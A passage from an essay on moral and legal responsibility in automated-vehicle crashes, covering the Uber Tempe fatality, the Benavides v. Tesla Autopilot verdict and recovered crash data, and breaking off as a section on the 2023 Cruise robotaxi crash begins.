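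Uber intended the system to drive the car on its own within set limits (Level 4), but on test runs a safety driver had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Vasquez's task was much like supervising partial automation, except that it was her job and her employer had trained her for it.

### The last six seconds

The timeline below follows the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar sensors measure distances with laser light.

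| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar classifies her as "other", standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
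| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
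| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Disengaged | Brakes |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path from its movements so far and a goal that depended on its classification. For example, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier movements. Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software represented her as a series of new objects that were either stationary or travelling along the lane beside the car's. Until the last moments, it did not predict that any of them would collide with the car.

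The software could also recognise a pedestrian away from a marked crossing, but it did not assign that pedestrian the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from the person's speed and direction if it classified them as a pedestrian for long enough, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

Uber's engineers deliberately built in the one-second delay, which they called action suppression. It began whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder (above 0.71 g) or more abrupt than they allowed the software to use. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the safety driver could take over, but the software did not alert her. If the hazard remained, the software braked to its limit only if that could prevent the collision, not merely to reduce its severity. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

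A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Police tests of the car's braking imply that it could stop from that speed in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so even if the car had braked at once, it might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber turned them off whenever its software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in seventeen and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and the car was travelling at almost exactly 43 mph, which the NTSB gives as the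 system's upper limit for avoiding pedestrians. But a British test centre, Thatcham Research, got a similar result on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

Vasquez could have seen Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view by 3.9 seconds before impact, after allowing for drivers not usually looking beyond their own lanes as they come out of a bend. That driver could have stopped in time by starting to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds. A driver with the 1.5-second reaction time used in the earlier examples would have had about 0.4 seconds to spare.

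### What the final report changed

Early analysts relied on the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, a four-page document from May 2018. The two reports differ in several ways.

| | Preliminary report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact, by radar and lidar | 5.6 seconds by radar, 5.2 by lidar |
| Classification | Unknown object, then vehicle, then bicycle | Repeated switching between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
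| People crossing away from a marked crossing | No mention | No provision in the software's design |
| Emergency braking | Not enabled while the software was driving | Held back for one second, then available only if it could prevent the collision |
| Alert | None in the design | None when the delay began; one 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Safety driver | Said she was monitoring the system's display and had not been using her phones | Phone streamed a television show for the whole trip; no interaction with the display before the crash |
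| Lighting | Herzberg crossed where street lights did not shine directly | Street lights were sufficient for a driver to see her |

Early coverage focused mainly on the disabled braking. Fortune (2018) reported that the system had detected Herzberg but that automatic braking was off, and KQED added that the system was not designed to alert the driver. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Three Takeaways from NTSB's Preliminary Report* highlighted false alarms and questioned Uber's decision to disable safety functions.

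The preliminary report made it reasonable to conclude that the car had recognised the danger and that one setting had stopped it from braking. Calvert and colleagues had only this report when they concluded in 2020 that the car was not under meaningful human control. They also wrote that the driver braked before the impact, but according to both NTSB reports she steered before it and braked afterwards. The final report supports their verdict on tracking but shows that the failure began about four seconds earlier. Even if Uber had enabled emergency braking, the software would have had little more than a second to use it.

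The final report also explains how the software worked, so we can ask, as tracking requires, what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. If Herzberg had been on a marked crossing, the software could have predicted that she would cross, provided it classified her as a pedestrian. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian where she actually was, it might have predicted her path. Its response to a person in the road therefore depended partly on painted lines and partly on whether its classification stayed the same, neither of which affected the reason to brake. The imaginary car that slowed for the stripes on a crossing had a cruder version of this fault.

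Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's past movements when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. According to Uber, this version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran the test itself, after engineers knew what had gone wrong, but the result suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information to avoid the crash.

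Uber built in the delay before braking because it worried that the software would detect hazards that did not exist and make violent manoeuvres to avoid them. The worry had some basis. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. The delay worked as the engineers intended, so the car did track their reasons for avoiding false alarms. But it did not respond to the stronger reason to reduce the force of a collision it could no longer prevent, a task the engineers had left to the safety driver.

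If tracking is judged for the software and driver together, as a defender of Uber's system could argue it should be, then it depends partly on the driver's attention. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from marked crossings. Together, the software and drivers had evidently dealt with many of them. But Vasquez had looked down for 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 mph to cover more than 500 metres.

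### What the safety driver knew

Vasquez is much more likely to meet the tracing condition than the drivers in the other early crashes. Uber gave its safety drivers at least three weeks of training, including exercises with motorised dummies that simulated people stepping into the road, and taught them about the system's limitations. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash.

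She also had good reason to know that others would hold her responsible. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber taught her about its ban on hand-held phones in June 2017, and posters beside the drivers' lounge repeated it. Uber had no record that she had signed the phone policy, but she had signed a general promise to follow the rules for drivers. Using a phone at the wheel was a "critical" offence, and the stated penalty was dismissal.

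Still, the final report does not show that Uber told its drivers about the one-second delay or the software's assumptions about pedestrians. But Vasquez could know that the software might fail without knowing how. Under the 2018 definition, which depends only on what a person is in a position to understand, the Tempe car may well have met the tracing condition through her. This result is odd, since she was not doing the job that made her a candidate. It follows because the definition does not require anyone to act on their understanding.

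The newer version of tracing also requires the person to be able to fulfil their role. The York researchers McDermid and Porter, in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, doubt that safety drivers can. They report expert opinion that people can concentrate on monitoring for at most 10 to 30 minutes. They also describe an experiment in which Volvo told drivers that an automated car would not respond to emergencies and that they must brake themselves. A third braked promptly, a third waited to see what the car would do, and a third never braked. McDermid and Porter argue that it is wrong to hold people responsible for something they very probably cannot do.

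They wrote in 2019, before the final report, and believed that Vasquez had been at the wheel for 19 minutes, which was only the time since she had last switched the software on. She had been on public roads for about 39 minutes, which strengthens their point about concentration. But her phone had been streaming since 9:16 p.m., before she reached a public road, so her inattention was not simply the result of a long effort to keep watch. Fatigue from such an effort can excuse a lapse, but it is a poor excuse for a distraction that was there from the start.

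### Engineers, managers and regulators

The evidence about the engineers shows what Uber knew as a company but doesn't identify any individual. Uber trained its drivers to watch for people crossing away from marked crossings, so somebody there knew that people do this, but somebody else may have written the software that left such crossings out. An engineer who knew about both the behavior and the omission could have understood the danger. If that knowledge was divided between a training team and a software team, perhaps nobody was in a position to understand it, although a manager could have learned both facts by asking both teams. Knowledge of the danger is easier to trace for the action suppression rule, because whoever designed it must have known that the car would sometimes withhold braking in a real emergency and depend on the driver.

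The evidence about the managers is stronger. In September and October 2017, they reduced the crew from two people to one. Until then, a second employee had sat beside the driver and noted unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made this simpler, and Uber said that combining the jobs allowed it to run more test cars. Vasquez began working alone that October. Fortune (2019) pointed out that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The change gave the driver more to do and removed a second observer, the person most likely to object if the driver watched a television show.

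Every test car had a camera facing the driver, so Uber's managers could have checked what drivers were doing. They told investigators that they checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. At least some managers therefore had direct evidence before the crash that multiple safety drivers used their phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

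It is harder to show who was responsible for acting on this evidence. Uber's self-driving unit had a technical system safety team but no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations had a safety manager's duties but no experience in the field. An executive in that position may have recognised the responsibility but lacked the training to meet it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would count this as a gap in active responsibility.

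Arizona's officials knew very little about the tests, largely because the state had not asked companies for information. A 2015 order by the governor let companies test automated cars if someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement when necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber always had a driver in the car and submitted nothing. The NTSB blamed insufficient oversight by the state's transport department, but the 2015 order had not told the department to require applications. The governor's office was responsible for that decision, and officials who could have demanded a safety plan cannot easily use their ignorance of its contents as an excuse.

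### Probable cause and criminal charges

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

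Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber before this report appeared in November 2019. The local prosecutor's office had a conflict of interest, so the case went to neighbouring Yavapai County, whose County Attorney found in March 2019 that there was no basis for criminal liability. Phillip Morgan, a York legal scholar writing with McDermid and Porter, thought a prosecution would probably have failed because it is notoriously difficult to convict a company of a killing. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family, so no civil court examined its conduct either. Morgan noted that an employer is usually liable for its employee's negligence, which makes it easier for victims to get compensation. A company can therefore pay compensation for a death without anyone having to prove that its engineers or managers did wrong.

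A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no trial jury heard the evidence about complacency or Uber's management.

The change of offence has some bearing on tracing. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury, and the prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant caused a death. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, a 2024 chapter on automation and criminal law, explains that American law commonly defines a reckless person as one who consciously disregards a substantial risk, and a negligent person as one who is unaware of the risk but should have noticed it. By pleading guilty to a reckless offence, Vasquez formally accepted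 that she had known of the danger. But defendants accept plea agreements for many reasons, including the risk of a longer sentence, so her plea is weaker evidence of what she was thinking than a finding at trial would have been.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to a person in Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' errors over the systems that had confused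 them.

Much of the Tempe record fits the idea. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged, although the NTSB found failures throughout the organisation that employed her. The software left her to handle every emergency that it could not, and did not alert her when it recognised one. The agency called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and its research review concluded that the more reliable a system is, the less likely its operator is to notice a failure. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, asked why anyone would watch television at the wheel, and pointed to the 73 trips she had completed successfully. He also attributed complacency to the managers who decided they no longer needed a second person because everything was going well.

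But Elish's concept concerns people who are blamed for something they could hardly control, and the evidence of distraction counts against applying it to Vasquez without qualification. She had a clear view, working brakes and two to four seconds to respond. The drivers who waited in Volvo's experiment were at least trying to follow the researchers' instructions. The camera filmed Vasquez putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive, but the phone was out of view there. The finding that she looked at it during the trip therefore rests on the direction of her gaze, the streaming records and the absence of any activity on the tablet, which together are strong evidence. The NTSB described one long glance as deliberate, which is hard to reconcile with its description of her distraction as a typical effect of automation.

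Both descriptions can be true. A manager can predict that some drivers in a dull and lonely job will pick up their phones, and each driver who does so still makes a choice. Vasquez deserved some blame, but the term "moral crumple zone" fits the way the criminal process ended, with her conviction and no public test of the decisions that made the distraction both likely and deadly. Uber was not fully protected, since it suspended its road tests for nine months, closed its Tempe operation and faced severe criticism from a federal agency. Experiments can measure how readily people blame the driver in such cases.

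### Roles that a hazard diagram leaves out

In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) used the crash to examine how safety engineers look for causes. They began with a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in rail and aviation. The knot in the middle is the event that engineers want to avoid, here a pedestrian in the path of the car. Threats that could lead to it are on the left and its consequences are on the right. Between them are barriers, such as object detection, the safety driver and emergency braking, along with the factors that weaken each barrier.

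They chose this method because it lets engineers record who is responsible for each barrier, but their diagram explicitly showed only three roles: Uber, the safety driver and the emergency services. It left out regulators and any pressure from company directors to deliver results. It did not include the second crew member as a role because Uber had already removed that person. It did not include regulatory review as a barrier because Arizona had none, and engineers usually draw only existing barriers.

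Ryan Conmy and colleagues took 17 findings from the NTSB's report and listed, for each one, who was involved, what duties they had and whether the finding had contributed to the crash. They judged that 11 findings had definitely contributed. Six of these concerned Uber, three regulators or lawmakers, one the safety driver and one Herzberg. They identified no legal duty behind any of the six Uber findings. The only contributors to whom they assigned even a potential legal duty were the safety driver and Herzberg.

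That pattern helps to explain the prosecution. Prosecutors could readily charge a driver who broke a familiar rule about attention, but no specific rule required a company to keep two people in a test car or to review its recordings. The number of findings means little, because one management failure can produce several, and the York team did not try to measure how much each contributed. They also drew the bow-tie themselves after the crash, so it cannot show what Uber's engineers would have overlooked beforehand. Because the NTSB named no engineers or managers, the team had to treat them all as "Uber". The method is more useful for identifying whose knowledge an investigator should examine than for establishing what those people knew.

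### Whether programmers had enough control

Even with the names of Uber's programmers, a prosecutor would have had to connect their work to a death that happened much later, with a distracted driver in between. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* argues that this is possible in principle. Under the simplest legal test of causation, conduct is a cause if the death would not have happened without it. Applied to software, this test includes far too many people, because countless decisions were necessary for the car to be on the road. The chapter therefore favours tests based on foreseeable risk, under which a programmer would have sufficient control if they could understand and foresee the risk that led to the harm, and if preventing it was part of their job.

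On this view, a badly designed algorithm for recognising objects or predicting their movements can be within a programmer's control. An attack by hackers that nobody could foresee is outside that control, and so is a pedestrian unexpectedly slipping and falling into the road. The chapter does not apply its test to the details of Tempe, but the failure to allow for people crossing away from marked crossings looks like a strong candidate for something within the programmers' control. Prediction was their work, and Uber expected such crossings, so a person walking across a city road at night was more foreseeable than one who slips.

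The driver's role makes the case harder, because a defence lawyer could say that Vasquez's distraction broke the causal connection, and a prosecutor could answer that the programmers should have foreseen it. The chapter notes that people supervise automation badly, but it suggests that the interface between car and driver is arguably not the programmers' responsibility. Somebody else, or nobody, might therefore be responsible for the missing alert at the start of the one-second delay. Limiting each person's criminal responsibility to their own part of the system is fair to individuals, but it can leave nobody responsible for the most dangerous connection between two parts.

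Training data raises a similar problem. The chapter suggests that programmers arguably could not foresee harm from data that other people mislabelled. Ryan Conmy and colleagues consider almost the same case, in which engineers train a car on a huge public set of road-sign images that contains mistakes. They think we might blame the engineers for choosing data that its curators never meant for safety-critical use. Their answer is more convincing, because an engineer can ask where data came from without checking every label.

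The chapter links its proposal to the tracing condition, which it says arguably becomes a requirement that someone could foresee the risks. That requirement covers the first part of the condition well, but it covers much less of the second part, which concerns a person's awareness of their own responsibility. A court can convict a programmer who foresaw a danger, even if the programmer sincerely believed that the driver was responsible for dealing with it. Under the tracing condition, that belief would be a warning that nobody was in the right position to answer for the system.

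### Causes, blame and understanding beforehand

Because the NTSB does not assign fault, it could name Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing as a contributing factor without deciding whether any official had acted wrongly. Federal law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages over an accident. A person can be blamed only if a standard applied to them and they had a fair opportunity to meet it. The criminal case addressed these conditions only for Vasquez, and it ended in a plea bargain.

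A person can contribute to a crash without understanding the system, as Arizona's officials may have done, or understand it well and deserve no blame, as with an engineer who warned about the delay and was overruled. To show that somebody met the tracing condition, an investigator needs evidence of what that person understood before the crash. Vasquez's training records are such evidence, as are the 18 phone violations that Uber's managers had dealt with by February 2018. For the decision to put one person in each car, the best evidence would be a risk assessment from 2017 that named whoever judged the change to be safe and gave their reasons. The NTSB's findings suggest that Uber had no adequate procedure for producing one.

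## The Key Largo crash and the 2025 verdict against Tesla

After the Tempe crash, no jury compared the driver's fault with the company's, because Vasquez pleaded guilty and Uber settled with Herzberg's family. A federal jury in Miami made that comparison in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, and assigned a third of the fault to the carmaker. The case concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked car and killed a woman standing beside it. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, it was the first of the Autopilot cases in which the victim was a third party. Unlike a driver who uses Autopilot, a bystander has had no chance to read Tesla's warnings.

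### What the driver did and what he expected

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the fullest account of the drive. In it, Beth Bloom, the federal judge in charge of the case, decided which claims could go to trial. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. The car kept steering itself, while the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he overrode it.

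During the next 66 seconds, McGee dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he survived with serious injuries.

McGee admitted his mistake at once, telling the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away. At 62 mph, he had about 11 seconds to respond.

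The driver testified that he had known Autopilot would not stop the car in every situation or respond to stop signs, and that driving safely was his job. But he had also thought it would stop for a parked car. A driver with these beliefs accepts responsibility for the driving but expects the car to correct an occasional mistake, so reaching for a phone seems less dangerous than it is.

McGee had owned the car for three months and had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut him out for inattention. Many were less than ten minutes apart. He frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

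### The claims and the defence

Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon argued that Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not meant for, it checked their attention only through their hands on the wheel, and the emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's own lane. The owner's manual limited the steering feature to "highways and limited-access roads", but the software let drivers turn it on along Card Sound Road. After the 2016 Florida crash, the NTSB had asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers more effectively. Tesla did not respond, and contends that NHTSA later rejected the recommendations.

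The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Bloom let a jury decide this claim partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

Tesla's public statements still came up at the trial. In 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that the car's radar would detect any large, dense object and trigger braking. McGee believed something similar about parked cars. But there was no evidence that he had heard Musk say it, and he attributed his beliefs to information on the car and, probably, online videos.

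In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash by speeding, looking for his phone and keeping his foot on the accelerator. It said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go'", and that tests of the most advanced cars of that year showed none could have avoided a crash at his speed. It added that the plaintiffs' experts had not found a comparable car with all the features they wanted. That claim does not rule out cars with one or two of those features.

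Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped him from accelerating. Drivers without Autopilot had also run that stop sign. One expert, Mary Cummings, thought McGee had relied on the car to "pick up his slack", although he had not said so. Her better argument was that the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended him from using Autopilot that day. This argument rests on his record of strikeouts and involves less guessing about his state of mind, but it doesn't show that he would have left the phone on the floor.

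### The verdict and the appeal

The jury deliberated for less than a day. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, the jury found the technology partly to blame for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and then failing to warn him that the road was ending. The figures below come from Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025), and the amounts are calculated from the percentages.

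| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | Jury's award | $129 million |
| McGee's share | 67% of $129 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share | 33% of $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | Jury's award | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | $42.6 million + $200 million | $242.6 million |

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant, so the verdict did not require him to pay his share. Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of the amount Tesla was ordered to pay.

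The two sides also disagreed about a pre-trial agreement that limited punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla based the limit on only its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce its total to about $172 million. The plaintiffs based it on the full $129 million, so on their reading the limit was $387 million and did not reduce the award.

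Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek reported in July that the attorneys general of all three states had backed the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no decision had been reported by early December 2026.

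### The missing crash data

After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer normally packages its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the file to make a video showing what the car detected and its planned path. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Tesla maintained for much of the lawsuit that it had never received a complete snapshot from McGee's car. The company had camera footage and some logs, but had found nothing more when it searched its servers using the car's identifiers.

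In fact, the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla within moments of the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre about two months later. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. Police kept the computers until 2024, when the plaintiffs' lawyers, who were close to going to trial without the snapshot, obtained them.

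The lawyers hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested powering on the Autopilot computer, but he objected because this might overwrite the file. He worked from a copy of the computer's contents and found the key data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

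The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence and asked Bloom to enter judgment against it. A manager on the Autopilot team had testified that somebody at Tesla probably took "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. But Bloom found too little evidence that the company had deliberately withheld anything. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the data. In a separate Florida case, another judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded orders to produce documents, as CleanTechnica (2025) reported.

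The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian at 116 feet (35 metres), but still planned a path through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs said this proved that the car had failed to warn McGee. Tesla's lawyer called the data "amazingly helpful" because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

By a rough calculation, a warning at 170 feet (52 metres) would probably have come too late. With the 1.5-second reaction time used in the earlier examples, McGee would have covered 42 of the 52 metres before braking. But the plaintiffs also said the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away. A warning at that distance could have given him just enough room to stop, if he had looked up at once.

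The snapshot is also direct evidence about tracking. The camera footage could show only that the Tahoe was visible, whereas the snapshot showed that the car's software had registered the relevant facts and the car had not acted on them. If the emergency braking was designed only for objects in the car's lane, the failure was built into the design and would have recurred. Tesla's argument that McGee was telling the car to go is less persuasive in an analysis of tracking than in court. On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account, a car that responds to the pedal can still fail to respond to the driver's more distant plan to hurt nobody.

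Without the recovered file, an analyst would have known much less about what the car detected, and Tesla would have sincerely but mistakenly said that there was nothing more to find. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a file never existed or the company failed to find it. The NTSB had also relied on Tesla to interpret the data after the 2016 Florida crash, but in Miami the company holding the evidence was the defendant. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Laws such as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act can require companies to keep and disclose such records, but the plaintiffs in Miami depended on two salvaged computers and a hacker their lawyers had to find.

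### What a share of the fault leaves open

The verdict does not establish that anyone met the tracing condition. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A car could fail either test even if its designers had never thought about the danger.

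Tracing also cannot be divided into percentages, because the same person has to both understand the car and accept responsibility for it. A jury could divide all the fault between a company whose engineers understood the car but left responsibility for accidents to the driver, and a driver who accepted responsibility but misunderstood the car, even though none of them would meet both requirements.

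McGee comes close to being that driver. He clearly knew that others would hold him responsible, and 23 strikeouts had given him ample reason to know that Autopilot needed his attention. That is enough on a lenient reading of tracing. He may fail on a strict reading, because he was wrong about the most important limitation, whether the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The evidence for that mistake is his later testimony, and a driver who has killed someone has an obvious reason to remember trusting the car. In his statements on the night of the crash, as quoted in Bloom's order, he mentioned the phone and cruise control but did not say he expected the car to stop. He was also able to do his job, unlike a driver in a control gap.

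Tesla had much relevant information before the crash. Someone had written the manual's limits on where to use Autopilot, the NTSB had sent its recommendations, and the company had recorded McGee's strikeouts. But a record on a server does not show that an employee read it or had the job of acting on it. If Bloom was right about the snapshot, Tesla had a crucial file for years and the people searching for it did not realise.

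After the verdict, Tesla said McGee was "solely at fault", according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. The statement resembles the disclaimers in the 2016 and 2018 crashes and is equally weak evidence of what any engineer thought.

The punitive damages are more relevant to tracing than the percentages. Tesla's motion quotes Florida's standard as "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter", which plaintiffs must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A jury that applied this standard presumably thought Tesla knew about a serious danger. That would support the first part of tracing but not the second, and it would not identify who at Tesla knew.

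The punitive damages award is also one of the most contested parts of the verdict. Tesla says that a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on a materially identical record earlier in 2025. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the award has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The percentages of fault alone do not settle that question, because a company could contribute less to a crash than the driver and still have acted recklessly.

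### Liability as an incentive

Even if nobody at Tesla accepted responsibility in 2019, the verdict might lead somebody to accept it before the next crash. A carmaker that pays nothing when drivers misuse its system has little financial reason to prevent the misuse. If it expects to pay part of the damages, it has a reason to put someone in charge of studying how owners use the system and to give that person the authority to change it. That person would be a much better candidate for tracing than anyone identified in the Miami evidence.

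Don Slavik, a lawyer with several cases pending against Tesla, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the jury's message was to "change what you're doing", but that it would probably take more verdicts. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that two specialists in vehicle data, Koopman and Nelson, thought Tesla needed to address the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads and its inadequate monitoring of drivers.

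Tesla and the Chamber of Commerce predict the opposite effect, that companies will abandon useful safety features if a reckless driver's misuse can cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chamber also points out that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make cars brake for hazards that do not exist and cause rear-end collisions. This is a real trade-off, and Uber's engineers had the same worry. The argument is less convincing for limits on where Autopilot works or for better monitoring, because a company can add both without making the car brake unexpectedly.

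There is little evidence yet about which prediction is right. Tesla had recalled its cars before the verdict, following NHTSA's investigation, but did not restrict Autopilot to the kinds of roads it was designed for. NHTSA later counted 20 crashes among recalled cars. The verdict may not change much while Tesla could still get it overturned.

Companies can also respond to liability by trying to limit it. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that a Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March 2026, and that one of Tesla's lobbying firms had recently begun working on the issue.

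Companies can also manage the risk by settling. In September 2026, Tesla confidentially settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A settlement preserves some of the incentive because it costs the company money, but it can keep the evidence from the public and from other carmakers. Benavides Leon's sister and Angulo said they had turned down a confidential offer because they wanted people to know how Tesla had treated them. If they had accepted it early on, the hacker might never have had a reason to look for the snapshot.

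## The San Francisco robotaxi crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. The car belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), and was operating without a driver (Level 4). Cruise had not asked anyone to watch the road, so investigators had no driver whose attention they could examine. In the Key Largo case, by contrast, the jury could assign two thirds of the fault to a driver.

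The fullest account of the crash is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) published with an annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Both firms were working for Cruise, which blacked out large parts of the annex as confidential. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

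### The two phases of the crash

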